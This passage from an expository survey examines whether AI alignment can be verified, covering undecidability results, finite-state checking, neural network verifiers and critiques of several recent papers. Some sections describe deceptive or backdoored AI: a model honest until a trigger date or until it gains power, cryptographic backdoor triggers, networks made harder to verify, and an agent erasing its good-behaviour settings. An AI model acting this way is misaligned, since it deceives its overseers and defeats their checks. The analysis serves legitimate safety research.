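Their most useful suggestion is a filter. The AI produces an output, J examines it, and if J rejects it, the system sends a substitute that J is known to accept. A one-line proof shows that the combined system satisfies J on every input, even if there are infinitely many, without anyone having to decide whether the AI itself is aligned. However, J must always halt with an answer. If the output is a computer program and J must accept it exactly when it would do no harm, J's task is again undecidable. J could instead accept only programs from a restricted class that it can check, but it would then reject some harmless ones.

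### Finite systems of unbounded size

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that making systems finite does not remove the undecidability either. This paper is an unreviewed preprint, as are those by Pérez-Acle, Franco and Gershenson and Agarwal. The central reduction is short enough for readers to check, but the newer claims in these papers deserve more caution.

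Part I of the paper concerns an AI that does not change. For unlimited inputs it relies on theorems by Rice and Gödel, and for finite systems on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the standard logical language of "and", "not", "every" and "some".

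The proof describes a computation as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. For any machine M, we can write a logical sentence stating that the first row shows M at its start, each later row follows from the previous one by M's rules, and M halts in some row. The statement "no finite grid fits this description" is true exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can confirm all true statements of this kind.

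Gumbau Mezquita concludes that exhaustive search can in principle settle whether an AI is safe on one given finite machine, but that no algorithm can settle whether an arbitrary AI is safe on finite machines of every size. The program B illustrates this if n now stands for the memory of the computer it runs on. An engineer could test B completely on a computer of any particular size, but B is safe on computers of every size if and only if M never halts.

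This correctly answers anyone who thinks that finiteness alone makes alignment decidable, but it is less damaging to Melo and colleagues than Gumbau Mezquita suggests. A hospital that owns one machine needs a guarantee for that machine, and any fixed limit on size makes the question decidable again. Gumbau Mezquita requires all sizes because an AI that modifies itself may become a different finite system, which is the subject of Part II of the paper. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving particular programs correct at every size. For example, the proof that a sorting program works covers lists of every length without examining them one by one.

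Part I concludes that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once. For an unrestricted class of programs the problem is worse, because undecidability rules out any checker that is sound, complete and always gives an answer, however slow it is. For a single finite system, the conclusion depends instead on the premise that alignment specifications need an especially expressive logical language, in which checking takes a very large amount of computation in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita asserts this premise without proving it, and many useful specifications, including the lift's, do not need such a language.

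### All programs, or this one

An engineer could reasonably object that Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, while she needs a proof for just one. People have proved many individual programs correct, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert. Even the agent A is easy to prove safe for some choices of M. For example, if M only counts upwards forever, A will never do the forbidden thing.

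The engineer also chooses what to build, so if she can't prove one design safe, she can try another. A sound but incomplete checker will reject some safe designs, but this matters little as long as it accepts one that meets her needs. Programmers already work this way when they use languages that accept only programs in a restricted form. The compiler rejects some harmless programs, but it can guarantee that every program it accepts is free of certain errors.

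For many prohibitions, she doesn't have to give up any safe behaviour. Suppose the forbidden act is a recognisable instruction, such as the signal that opens a safe. She can put any program inside a wrapper that blocks this signal. The wrapped program is provably safe, and if the original was safe, it behaves as before but runs slightly slower. This makes the Goldbach program provably safe without anybody settling the conjecture. The wrapper must recognise the forbidden act before it happens, which is simple for an electrical signal but hard for deception. It also can't make a program answer its customers, because it only blocks actions.

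Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from programs built to defeat the checker and is not typical of programs in general. This supports the engineer's view, but it is weak evidence about trained AIs because they are not random programs.

The objection is therefore right that the theorem implies nothing about a single AI. It has less force when the task is to judge a whole class of programs. A regulator who must assess every company's system faces this task, as does a gatekeeper program that vets code written by an AI agent. Both can still use a sound checker, but it will reject some safe programs or fail to reach a verdict on them.

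Developers of trained neural networks are in between. They have a single system, but they didn't choose its weights to make a proof possible, so they have nothing like the lift's invariant. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof, but it does mean they cannot count on a general procedure to find out whether one exists.

### A safe agent that set theory cannot prove safe

An individual safe program need not have a proof of safety. The lift controller that searches for a contradiction in set theory was one example, and a helpful assistant could run the same search between its tasks. It would go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof of 0 = 1 from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and do the forbidden thing if it found one.

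As with the lift, if ZFC is consistent then the assistant is safe but ZFC cannot prove it. A proof of safety would also prove that ZFC is consistent, because the search would eventually reach any proof of 0 = 1, so if it never succeeds, no such proof exists. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside ZFC. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

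Adding the consistency of ZFC as an axiom closes this gap, but somebody could write an assistant that looks for contradictions in the enlarged theory, and the gap would reappear. Pérez-Acle shows that every sound system of checkable certificates has such a gap, and that it begins at programs not much longer than the system's rules. The proof uses a program that contains those rules, searches for a certificate of its own safety, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A sound system can't issue that certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. So the search fails, and the program is safe but has no certificate.

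*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave in undecidable ways.

In practice, the gap should worry engineers very little. An engineer who relies on proofs in ZFC has in effect already accepted that ZFC is consistent, and she could also remove the strange routine from the assistant or block the forbidden act. The example refutes the general principle that a safe program must be provably safe, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary AI systems resemble this exception.

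### Real computers have finite memory

Halting is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory, but no such machine exists. A computer with B bits of memory has 2ᴮ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, it must halt or return to an earlier state within 2ᴮ steps, and if it returns to an earlier state, it loops forever. A checker can therefore run it for 2ᴮ steps and see whether it does anything forbidden. Agarwal accepts that today's language models are not Turing machines in the strict sense, because they have fixed context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once) and limited numerical precision.

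The argument based on the Gödel-style assistant also fails on a real computer, because memory is finite and the assistant can examine only the proofs that fit in it. If none of them yields a contradiction, a complete record of the search proves that the assistant is safe on that computer.

So the objection is right that the question is decidable for finite systems, and each one has a proof or a counterexample, but that doesn't make either one practical to find. Checking a closed machine as small as the earlier 300-part controller may take 2³⁰⁰ steps, or more than 10⁶⁴ years at a billion billion steps a second. Roughly twice the machine's memory is enough for the check, because simulating its B bits takes about B bits and counting up to 2ᴮ steps takes about B more. For a closed machine like this, the obstacle is therefore time, rather than the need for a much larger computer that Melo and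 colleagues describe.

Cleverer checkers may avoid running every step, but there are limits on how much time they can save. Franco and Gershenson find that when an agent's context, values and running time are all bounded, deciding whether it is safe is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect that no fast algorithm exists for these problems, though nobody has proved it.

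One of Pérez-Acle's results needs no such unproved assumption. Suppose a checker always correctly determines whether a program does the forbidden thing within its first T steps. We can then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, does the forbidden thing if the verdict is "safe", and stops harmlessly if it is "unsafe". If the checker finished well before T, its verdict would be wrong. The checker must therefore take nearly T steps on this program, about as long as running the program and watching.

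Checking can still be feasible when T is small. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that attackers have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown from people. But the paper also shows that a randomised algorithm can certify safety over a limited number of future steps in polynomial time.

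The size of the memory may also be unclear. An agent that can rent servers, or store notes on a website and read them later, can use far more memory than its original computer has. The total is still finite, but an engineer who relies on this must state a bound, which becomes one of the assumptions in E.

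## The cost of checking a fixed neural network

A neural network has a fixed, known amount of memory if its training has ended and it cannot use outside computers or storage. Suppose it reads prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Because the system is finite, it is decidable whether any of them produces a forbidden answer, but no computer could ever test them all.

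However, verifiers can reason about a whole region of inputs at once instead of trying each input separately, which sometimes makes the problem easy.

### How verifiers use bounds and cases

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly determine whether that formula breaks a linear limit anywhere in a box of inputs. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns (combinations of on and off), or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That number is finite, so whether the network breaks the limit is decidable even with infinitely many real-valued inputs.

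*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test with 45 networks of this size, which compute turning advice for aircraft to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, so most of the patterns can never occur. If the units form six layers of 50, at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns are geometrically possible, still far too many to check individually.

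A network with two units shows how verifiers avoid this. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. Unit A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, unit B outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs y = A + B. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each unit and uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification, because the method ignores that A and B are never on together. There are two ways to do better.

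1. Split into cases. If x is at least 0, then B is 0 and A is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is below 0, the same argument works with A and B swapped.
2. Use bounds that depend on x. Over this range A is never more than (x + 1)/2, and B is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting.

The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines the two. It first computes linear bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose, it picks a unit that could be either on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Units that are always on or always off throughout the region never need splitting. In the worst case, every split leaves two undecided cases, so the number of cases keeps doubling.

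### What Katz and colleagues proved

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given box makes a ReLU network's output satisfy given linear inequalities, which here describe a violation. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the activation pattern of a violating input. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

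We can see why the problem is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause. Let each letter be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, add a unit that computes

max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r).

The unit for each clause outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values such as 0.5, each letter also gets two units that together compute max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input makes all of these quantities zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

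The competition includes 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, half of them solvable. The organisers know the answers in advance, so they use these networks to catch bugs in the verifiers.

For transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete. The proof concerns a simplified design in which each position attends to exactly one other position. EXPSPACE-complete problems need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and this requirement, unlike the hardness of 3-SAT, doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. But the result can only apply when input length has no fixed limit. If prompts can have at most 1,000 tokens, a prompt that produces a forbidden answer is a short proof that the model can give one, and anyone can check it by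 running the model once.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, which had 3,618 questions about 553 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing was a bad strategy. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because the 18 questions about this network range from altering one pixel to altering all 150,528. Another family of networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

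The vision transformers in the competition were much smaller, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters in two or three layers. The team that supplied them made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each image, competitors had to determine whether changing every colour value by at most 1/255 could change the answer. A language model has billions of parameters, and a specification for its behaviour would have to cover much more than tiny changes to one input.

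A set of questions called safeNLP comes closer to language. Its designers took sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classified the lists. The verifier then had to prove that the small network correctly classifies every possible list in a box containing all the generated variations of a sentence. Such a proof does not cover the language model, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

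Designers can also train networks to make proofs easier, a method called certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained this way, using 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. If each ran for the full 1,000 seconds, together they took nearly 35 days of computing. One of the networks classified 83.5% of images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

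Even a finished proof depends on assumptions about how the computer calculates. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues found that whether an output very close to the limit counts as a violation can depend on how the software does the arithmetic. They used a single software version to make the competition's results repeatable, but they concede that this doesn't resolve such borderline cases in general.

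### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A tractable verifier is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. A verifier can have any two of these properties. A solver that works through all the cases is sound and complete but may be very slow. Interval bounds are sound and fast but reject some good networks. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but unsound, because it also approves misaligned networks.

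The theorem of Katz and colleagues implies that a verifier that is sound and complete for all ReLU networks cannot be tractable unless P = NP. This computational result is enough to establish the trilemma, but Agarwal also claims that a separate statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, because a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs.

The example is a classifier with a single parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that never tests an input in that interval can't tell them apart.

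Agarwal quantifies this. Testing n inputs divides the range into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which is 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of that gap. All classifiers with θ inside the gap produce the same outputs on the tests, so a sound verifier must reject them all. It therefore rejects aligned classifiers over an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine tests, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, it rejects every aligned classifier.

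But these nine tests are badly chosen. The bound holds only if someone places the boundary after the verifier has chosen its tests, and a verifier normally receives the specification first. If the verifier knows that the boundary is 0.05, it can test x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is 0.05 or more. This one test decides every case except θ = 0.05.

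A verifier that reads the parameter θ can compare it with 0.05 and get the right answer every time without running any tests, so it is sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system as its input, but the proof assumes the verifier can only query the system for outputs.

This mistake undermines the claim that the two barriers are independent. Whether a ReLU network obeys a linear limit everywhere in a box depends on infinitely many inputs, but if P = NP, a fast algorithm could answer correctly for every network by reading the weights. So if the statistical barrier applied to verifiers that read the weights, it would prove that P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. The barrier does apply to people who can only send inputs and look at outputs, such as a customer testing a company's model over the internet.

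Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but failed at 64% and above. Agarwal presents the failure on the full square as the gap that the statistical theorem guarantees. However, 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could determine whether the network meets the specification by solving at most 529 small linear programming problems. The network may also violate the specification, since it was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, in which case the verifier was correct not to certify it.

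### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verification becomes impossible when it is most needed. More capable systems can do more damage, so people will demand lower error rates. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and errs once in a billion will fail about every 11.6 days. Yao claims that checking for such low error rates is intractable and that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems.

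The first claim is that verification is coNP-complete, so deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that reads m bits, acting safely if they make the formula true and unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input. Otherwise, it fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so its error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ. Checking whether the error rate is below any threshold smaller than 2⁻ᵐ is therefore as hard as checking whether the formula is always true.

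The proof is correct, but it requires that the system can represent any formula, that every input counts equally, and that the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. An error rate of one in a billion meets the last condition only if the system has 29 or fewer input bits, which allow at most about 540 million possible inputs, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. For a system with 100 input bits, the proof covers only error rates below about 10⁻³⁰. As systems grow, the proof covers fewer of the error rates anyone would demand in practice, which is the opposite of what Yao concludes. Deciding exactly whether a large system's error rate exceeds one in a billion may still be hard, but this proof doesn't show it, and random testing can estimate the rate.

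The argument for the second claim treats each possible network as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao defines a network's safety margin as a distance from its decision boundary, and calls the network robustly safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao argues that some small change to the parameters will always reduce the margin, so every safe network has unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it and the safe set has no volume.

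This doesn't work for a network whose margin is above ε. Yao assumes the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so if a network's margin is 2ε, all networks close enough to it have margins above ε and are also safe. These networks fill a small ball with positive volume. Arbitrarily small changes can make a network unsafe only if its margin is exactly ε. In Agarwal's example, the aligned classifiers fill 5% of the parameter's range.

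In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies of a simple kind (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. If safe policies had zero volume in the space sampled, a random sample would almost certainly contain none, yet Yao presents this result as support for the theorem.

Another theorem in the paper counts behaviours instead of measuring volume. There are 2^(2ᵐ) ways to assign a yes or a no to every m-bit input, so if exactly one of them is safe, the safe fraction is one in 65,536 for m = 4 and falls rapidly as m grows. But most specifications allow many behaviours. If a specification forbids "yes" on three inputs and allows anything elsewhere, one in eight of all behaviours satisfies it, however large m is. Rare behaviours also aren't necessarily hard to find. For example, beginning programming students can write correct sorting functions, even though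 these are a tiny fraction of all functions on lists.

### Telling the truth until a certain date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no research can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. He says a language model might have learned either to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie to achieve its goals. Every observation before that moment would fit both possibilities equally well.

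That date has passed, but a later one would make the same point. Arvan also describes the number of possible prompts as uncountably large. The number is finite for a model with a fixed context window, but 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ is more than enough for his argument. He is right that finite testing cannot logically exclude the second function.

Arvan's argument works equally well against any prediction. Every aspirin ever taken fits both "aspirin relieves pain" and "aspirin relieves pain until next January", so if the argument showed that we can't have good reason to trust an AI, it would show the same about aspirin. This is the problem of induction, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated with the word "grue". It applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. All the emeralds anyone has seen so far are both green and grue, but nobody expects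 emeralds first observed after that date to be blue.

This argument would also count against Arvan's own remedy, which is to control AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and is consistent with the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next January.

People usually reject the aspirin hypothesis because it is needlessly complicated. The dated function is also more complicated than plain honesty, since a network that computes it needs a way to detect the date and a second behaviour to switch to. But simplicity is less reassuring about an AI than about aspirin. The rule "pursue a goal, and tell the truth while that helps" is short and mentions no date, yet a capable system that followed it might behave perfectly until it had the power to do otherwise. Arvan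 points out that language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

Internal evidence is a better reply to Arvan. His two functions agree on all past inputs and outputs, but networks that compute them must differ inside. A fixed network has no clock, so it can get the date only from its input, and a tester can give it a false date now. Evidence that the model has gained power over people is much harder to fake, and Arvan is right that researchers can only simulate such situations. But a verifier that uses the weights can prove things about inputs that nobody has tested. The proof about the two-unit network covered infinitely many inputs in two cases. Arvan's conclusion that no research could settle the question is therefore too strong, though nobody can yet produce such a proof for large language models.

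Interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network do, might help. Someone who understood that A and B are the positive and negative parts of x would know at once that only two cases matter. Agarwal lists as an open question how strong a guarantee combining interpretability with verification of a limited region could provide.

Internal evidence also has a limit. Yao describes a policy with a cryptographic backdoor whose trigger depends on a secret key. Even someone who can read every parameter would have to break the cryptography to find the trigger. This limit matters if an attacker may have tampered with a network, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such backdoors.

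### Worst cases and ordinary networks

NP-completeness means that, if P ≠ NP, every fast verifier fails on some networks. It doesn't establish how common those networks are. Großmann acknowledges that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

Yao replies that the worst case is the right standard for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. But this confuses the worst input with the worst network. A proof already covers the worst input, because it covers every input in the region. The hardness theorem is about the worst network, such as one built from a difficult logic puzzle, and a system doesn't become such a network by searching for damaging inputs. Yao's reply is stronger if an AI or an attacker designs the network to resist checking.

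A designer can make a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. A program called ReluSplitter does this by altering units that are always on or always off, so that a verifier has to consider both cases. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it is built as well as on what it does.

Designers can use the same fact to reduce the computation needed for verification. In a two-level lattice network, the output is the largest of several values, each of which is the smallest in a group of linear formulas. The output therefore exceeds a given limit only when every formula in at least one group exceeds it, and a verifier can check whether any input makes this happen by solving one linear programming problem per group. The largest networks of this type in the competition have 64 groups. The same network written as an ordinary stack of layers is the one with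 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and a general-purpose verifier that doesn't exploit the lattice structure may need much more computation.

The competition results are also a poor guide to how hard typical questions are. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the image sets and left out images that a basic method could verify, which makes verification look harder than it usually is. But the networks are mostly small and the specifications narrow, which makes it look easier. Agarwal leaves open how much of a language model's input space a sound and tractable verifier could cover at current scale.

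## Systems that learn, change themselves and interact

A proof about a network's weights applies only to those weights. If the developer trains the network further, S becomes a different system and someone has to verify it again. E can change too, sometimes because of S. Suppose a bank proves that its fraud detector flags every payment that fits any of 50 known patterns. Once criminals notice, they will look for new ones. The proof is still correct, but it covers a smaller share of the fraud.

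This problem is separate from undecidability and from the amount of computation that checking requires. Even an exact specification that is quick to check gives no lasting guarantee if the system or its surroundings stop matching the model.

### Two stable agents that are unstable together

Two shops set their prices with computer programs. Let x be the number of pounds by which the first shop's price exceeds its usual level, and let y be the same for the second shop. On its own, each program halves this gap every day, so x′ = 0.5x, where x′ is the next day's value of x. After ten days less than a thousandth of the gap remains, and an engineer can easily prove that each program is stable.

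Now suppose that each program also follows the other shop's price:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.7y

y′ = 0.7x + 0.5y

Adding the equations gives x′ + y′ = 1.2(x + y), so the combined gap grows by 20% a day. If both prices start £1 too high, each is about £6.19 too high after ten days and £38 after twenty.

An engineer who knows about the coupling can prove the instability as easily as the stability. If the coupling strength is c instead of 0.7, each day multiplies x + y by 0.5 + c and x − y by 0.5 − c. For positive c, the pair is stable when c is below 0.5 and unstable when it is above.

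The engineer doesn't need to know c exactly. Suppose it can change every day but always stays between 0 and 0.4. If neither gap is larger than G today, neither can be larger than 0.5G + 0.4G = 0.9G tomorrow. The prices therefore return to normal however c varies within that range. But somebody has to justify the limit of 0.4. If the programs learn from sales data that following a rival raises profits, c might rise to 0.7, and the proof would no longer apply.

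Verifying the shops separately doesn't avoid this difficulty. Suppose the first shop's engineer assumes that the rival's price never strays more than £1 from its usual level. With c = 0.7, she can prove that her own shop's price, if it starts near its usual level, stays within £1.40 of it, because 0.5 × 1.40 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.40. The second shop's engineer can prove the same about his. But each proof assumes that the other shop's price stays within £1, and neither engineer can prove a limit below £1.40. With c = 0.4, each can prove that their shop's price stays within £1 as long as the other's has done so. Together, these proofs show that if both prices start near their usual levels, they stay within £1 of them indefinitely.

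Engineers may also be wrong about whether two agents are coupled at all. If a proof assumes that the agents are isolated, but they find a way to exchange messages, the proof doesn't apply to them.

### The case for "bounded alignment"

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that an AI with general intelligence is too complex for anyone to guarantee its behaviour, and that perfect alignment is therefore impossible even in principle. It is a position paper and contains no proofs.

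1. A useful general agent must work out much of its behaviour as it goes along. Nobody can state a goal so completely that it excludes every harmful way of reaching it, and the world keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw. The agent therefore needs autonomy, motivation of its own and lifelong learning.
2. An agent like this is an autonomous complex adaptive system, and it works in an environment that is also complex and that its own actions change.
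3. Its behaviour emerges from the interaction between the two, so nobody can anticipate every situation or predict whether the behaviour will be aligned.
4. Its values emerge in the same way, and further learning can change them.
5. Its senses and abilities differ greatly from ours, so people and the agent may have no shared concepts in which to agree about values.

Minai concludes that the most we can hope for is bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily optimal. We expect no more of well-behaved people and trained animals.

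The first premise depends partly on Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. Under this definition, a system without goals of its own can't be generally intelligent. The definition doesn't settle whether a less independent system could do the work people want done. Minai thinks it couldn't and claims that even a robot waiter would need imagination, introspection and self-motivation to be useful, but gives no evidence for this.

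The third premise is true but too weak to support Minai's conclusion. Nobody can predict which buttons a lift's passengers will press, or what the two shops will charge if c varies between 0 and 0.4, yet there are proofs about both systems. Emergent values don't rule out proof either, since the drug pump keeps to its dose limit even if an AI adviser's values drift until it tries to poison the patient.

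The premises support only the narrower conclusion that nobody can prove such an agent will behave well in every respect. Some of its properties could still last. Minai's recommendations include immutable built-in features that limit misalignment, which assumes that some properties can survive learning. Minai also warns that a capable agent could erase its "factory settings" for good behaviour, gradually or by choice, which is a good reason to put a limit where the agent can't rewrite it.

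Bounded alignment would be hard to verify. To specify it, someone would have to put numbers on "almost always" and "almost everyone" and say how often each kind of situation occurs. An agent that changes its environment also changes those frequencies. If people found 99.9% of the agent's actions acceptable last year, that figure may not hold for the situations the agent has helped create this year.

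### Simple rules with undecidable futures

A system's long-run behaviour can be undecidable even if the system has no intelligence and doesn't learn. John Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule based on its neighbours' states. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns in the Game of Life work as general-purpose computers, so someone can design a starting pattern in which a particular shape appears if and only if a given computation halts. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every starting pattern, whether that shape will ever appear.

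Matthew Cook proved that even a single row of cells can carry out any computation when the cells follow a rule called Rule 110. Under this rule, a cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1.

So can a single point that moves around a plane by a few linear rules. Take a Turing machine whose tape holds decimal digits. Write the digits from the machine's current position rightwards as x = 0.352, and the digits to its left, nearest first, as y = 0.71. To move one place to the right, the machine takes the first digit off x and puts it at the front of y:

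x′ = 10x − 3 = 0.52

y′ = (y + 3)/10 = 0.371

Both formulas are linear, and the first digit of x determines which formulas apply. Each internal state of the machine has its own square of the plane. Deciding whether the point ever enters the "halt" square is then the halting problem.

This is a question of reachability, the engineers' term for whether a system ever enters a given set of states. Reachability matters for safety because many specifications forbid certain states. It is easy to work out whether the two shops' prices settle down, because the same linear rule always applies. If the shops' programs used different rules for different price ranges, as real programs often do, no method could answer every reachability question about every such pair of programs, even with only two prices to track.

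These results depend on unlimited space or precision. A tape a million digits long requires x to a million decimal places, so ordinary rounding or a tiny disturbance would destroy the computation. People can also still prove particular facts about these systems. In the Game of Life, nothing spreads faster than one cell per step, because each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours. So a cell 100 places from the nearest live one will still be dead after 99 steps, however complicated the pattern is.

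### Can an agent trust its successor?

An agent that can rewrite its own code faces a particular difficulty. Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that an action is safe. It is considering replacing itself with B, a faster agent that carries out a proposed action exactly when it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Before switching on B, A tries to prove that everything B does will be safe.

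For each action b, A must therefore prove

Prov(safe(b)) → safe(b),

which means "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". This looks harmless, but Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, makes it a very strong demand. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, for any theory T at least as powerful as standard arithmetic:

if T ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then T ⊢ X.

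A formal system T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if T can also prove X. This limits an AI, A, that uses T to decide whether to approve another AI, B, which acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. To approve B for all possible actions, A would have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves Prov(X) → X but does not prove X. Then adding "not X" to T gives a consistent theory, T*. Since T* proves both "not X" and Prov(X) → X, it proves that T does not prove X. This is equivalent to T* being consistent, so T* proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out for a consistent theory, so T must prove X.

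In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty a self-modifying AI has in trusting its successor's reasoning, which became known as the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the first agent must endorse in advance every judgement the second might make, when it can't prove that even its own present reasoning is sound.

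The obstacle doesn't make B unsafe. People who believe that T proves only true statements can conclude that B's actions will be safe, and so can an agent that has this belief as an extra axiom. But if A reasons in T plus the axiom "T is sound", and B reasons only in T, then B cannot approve a successor as strong as itself. Each generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before, so a finite number of extra axioms allows only a finite number of generations.

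Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline in deductive power. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of belief instead. It derives Löb's theorem from self-referential sentences and three conditions on the agent: it believes the consequences of its beliefs; if it believes something, it believes that it believes it; and it believes whatever its logic proves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that meet these conditions, and the paper shows that these logics become inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself. It offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to give up some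 of the assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem, so it describes a reasoner that differs from the standard one.

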